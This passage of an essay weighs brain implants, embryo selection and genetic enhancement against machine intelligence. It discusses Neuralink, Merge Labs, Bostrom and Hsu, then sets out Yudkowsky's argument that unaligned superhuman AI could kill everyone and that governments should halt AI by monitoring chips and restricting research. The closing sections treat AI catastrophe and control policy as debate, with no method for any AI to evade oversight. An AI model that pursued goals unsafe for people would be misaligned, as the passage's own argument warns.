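Jiang (2026) notes in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that everyone in these studies acted through an ordinary body, so the measurements cannot rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the head. Jiang doubts that such a stream would be orders of magnitude faster, because brains evolved to control bodies that move at a certain pace. The question is still open, but an implant could help answer it. If a user communicated several times as fast as the best typists and speakers, at the same accuracy, the limit on ordinary communication would have to lie in the body.

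So far there is no sign of this. ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* reports that Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, reached 9.51 bits per second with only about 15% of his electrodes working. Later participants have had better signals, yet the published scores are only slightly above 10. The cursor test may be limiting the scores, but the results look more like people approaching the speed of a mouse than exceeding it.

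### What a wider channel would add

If a person can think of what to say only so fast, then

*useful rate = the smaller of thinking rate and channel rate*

If people think at 10 bits per second, a perfect implant would let an average typist, who manages 4.3, work up to 2.4 times as fast. An advanced typist would gain nothing, and neither would an average typist who learned to dictate. Zheng and Meister suggest that Musk could use a telephone instead of an implant. If the limit is 50 bits per second, the gain over talking would still be at most 28%, because speech already carries 39 on the measure that gives these higher figures.

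For someone who cannot speak or type, even a few bits per second are an enormous gain. Jiang expects early improvements to be large and later ones to shrink, as the time people need to form and confirm an intention becomes the limit. A decoder may detect a word that the user considered and rejected, or was only reading. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, address the concern that speech implants could decode private inner speech. If the user has to approve each sentence before the computer sends it, more electrodes won't speed up the approval.

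Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics and so has a financial interest in selling electrodes, accepts a limit of 10 to 50 bits per second. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he still wants high data rates, for two reasons. First, a device may have to collect a lot of data to find a little information. A speed camera, for example, needs a sharp picture to read a number plate that contains only a few dozen bits. Second, people want to experience things for themselves. Telling a robot to play golf takes very few bits, but it is less fun than playing. Both points are right, but neither suggests that an implant would make anyone better at mathematics.

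Communication from the machine to the person can be sped up more than communication in the other direction. *Leverage Laws* (2026) estimates that a person can tell an AI agent at most about 20 bits per second, roughly the rate of speech, but argues that a good diagram can convey far more than the equivalent prose. People can already take in diagrams by eye, so better diagrams would probably help a programmer who can't keep up with her agents more than a brain implant would.

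### Bostrom's case against implants

Nick Bostrom made much of this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, before Neuralink existed. He gave several reasons for expecting machine intelligence to arrive before implants could make people superintelligent:

- Surgery risks infection, bleeding and damage to the brain. A patient with a severe disability may accept these risks, but a healthy person has much less to gain.
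- Healthy people can get most of the benefits from a computer outside the body, using their eyes and hands.
- Brains don't store ideas in a common format, so a computer can't simply copy knowledge into one.
- More incoming data would not speed up thinking unless the parts of the brain that make sense of it also improved. That means nearly the whole brain, and an artificial replacement for it would be an AI.

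His last point is the most damaging, because it applies even if surgery becomes perfectly safe. Anyone who could build the replacement could run it in a data centre instead of implanting it. Jiang supports the point about formats with the example of piano playing. A pianist's skill depends on her own hands, muscles and years of correcting mistakes, so her pattern of brain activity would not fit another person's body.

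The best answer to Bostrom is that an implant need not carry messages. The two halves of the brain are joined by roughly 200 million nerve fibres and cooperate without sending each other sentences. If a machine could work with the brain in the same way, holding half-formed ideas or searching memory, their exchanges would not have to pass through the slow stage that Zheng and Meister measured. Nobody knows why people can pursue only one train of thought at a time, so nobody can rule out that a machine could help them pursue several. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering" may be able to bypass the limit, but also said the reason for it is unknown.

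This is possible in principle, but it is a long way from any existing device. The halves of a brain grow together from before birth, whereas an adult would have to learn to use the machine, if that can be done at all. Even if it worked, only the machine's side could be upgraded every year. As it improved, it would do more of the thinking and the human would contribute less, much as happened in chess.

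### What the companies plan

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that merging with machines was probably the best outcome people could hope for. He later co-founded Merge Labs, which announced itself in January 2026 with about $250 million in funding, some of it from OpenAI. According to its launch statement, Merge Labs is a research laboratory that aims to bridge biological and artificial intelligence. It plans to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes and to send and receive information with ultrasound and similar methods, without putting implants into brain tissue. The statement includes no measured rate of communication. If the approach worked for healthy people, it would answer Bostrom's objection about surgery, but not the one about the rest of the brain.

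Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) reports that Neuralink engineers connected one participant's speech implant to Grok, an AI agent that can carry out tasks on a computer. He could also phone his wife, using a synthetic voice fed directly into the call. This is the closest anyone has come to Musk's symbiosis, but the participant was giving an agent instructions, which other people do by talking. Neuralink did not publish the system's speed or accuracy.

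Musk's timetable is more ambitious. He said at the end of 2025 that Neuralink would start high-volume production in 2026 and make the surgery almost entirely automatic, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk*. Neuralink can produce implants before a regulator approves them, but it can't sell them to the public until then.

### Changing the brain itself

If thinking is the bottleneck, the obvious alternative is to improve the brain. Hsu, who argued that engineers could not find a mind by blind search, hoped genetics could do this. He noted in Nautilus that thousands of genetic variants each have a small effect on cognitive ability. He estimated very roughly that a person with the favourable version of every variant would be about 100 standard deviations above average, with an IQ of over 1,000.

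A figure like this comes from treating genetic variants like coin tosses. If 10,000 variants each had an equal effect and a 50% chance of being favourable, the average person would have 5,000 favourable ones, with a standard deviation of 50. Someone with all 10,000 would be 100 standard deviations above average. The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that the effects keep adding up far beyond anyone who has ever lived. Variants that are harmless separately might not be harmless together. IQ also ranks people against one another, so nobody knows what a score of 1,000 would mean.

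Selecting embryos offers much less. Couples who use IVF can test several embryos and choose one. Shulman and Bostrom estimated in 2014 that choosing the best of ten might add 11.5 IQ points, if tests could predict differences among them with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. Choosing the best of 100 would add 18.8, less than twice as much. In 2019, Ehud Karavani and colleagues found that tests were far less accurate than that, and expected a gain of about 2.5 points. Hsu co-founded a company that tests embryos, so he has a commercial interest in embryo selection.

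Bigger gains would require editing many genes safely, or turning embryonic cells into eggs and sperm so that a laboratory could run several rounds of selection before anyone was born. Neither method is ready for use in people.

Even if genetic enhancement were ready tomorrow, a baby born in 2027 might not begin serious research until about 2050. A child from an embryo chosen in 2015, when Hsu wrote his article, would be about ten now. A mathematician working with Claude has already proved the Riemann hypothesis. Hsu acknowledged that machines might be expected to improve faster than a species that changes "one generation at a time", but he thought advances in genomics would allow rapid progress. He also thought machines might eventually surpass enhanced humans.

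### Stopping AI so that people can catch up

Some people who accept that enhancement would lose the race want governments to stop the race. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who answered Chollet on MIRI's behalf. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody knows how to give a superhuman AI goals that are safe for people, and a failed attempt could kill everyone, so there may be no second try.
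2. Today's researchers are unlikely to solve this in time, partly because they can't reliably distinguish a good solution from one that only looks good.
3. Governments should therefore halt the development of more powerful AI everywhere.
4. People should use the time to make some humans considerably more intelligent, because they would have a better chance of solving the problem.

This is the most demanding form of the preference claim. It also gives up the precedence claim, because nobody would need to halt AI if augmented people were going to arrive first.

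In *Time* magazine in 2023, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs. Under his proposal, governments would track sales of advanced chips and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. In the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares proposed international monitoring of anyone with more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 and a ban on publishing research that makes AI training more efficient. They also recommended work on making people smarter.

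Politically, the plan depends on the United States, China and everyone else believing that the danger is real and that their rivals are complying. Vinge thought competition made such bans futile. His argument is weaker if each government thinks that winning the race would kill its own people too, because it would then gain nothing by cheating. A ban is also easier to enforce than one on software piracy, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips.

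Enforcing a halt gets much harder over time. If better methods kept making computation about three times as effective every year for the 25 years it takes to raise a researcher, the gain would be about 850 billionfold. A training run that needs 10²⁷ operations today would then need about 10¹⁵, which a good laptop could do in under an hour. The trend would surely slow, especially under a ban, but the calculation shows why Yudkowsky and Soares want to restrict research as well as chips. Governments would have to stop people from discovering and sharing ideas for a generation, which is much more intrusive than inspecting data centres. The halt could be shorter if adults could be enhanced, but nobody has found a way to do that.

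If we wait, people will also die of diseases that more powerful AI might have helped to cure. Whether that is worth accepting depends mostly on how likely one thinks the catastrophe is. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million will find the plan absurd, while someone who thinks it is one in three may find it cautious.

The last step of the argument is the weakest. More intelligent people might understand the danger better, but they would also be better at building the machines, and intelligence does not guarantee caution. Hsu wanted enhanced humans partly because he expected them to invent better machine learning methods. A halt would therefore have to apply to the enhanced researchers too, until they had solved the problem it was meant to give them time to work on.
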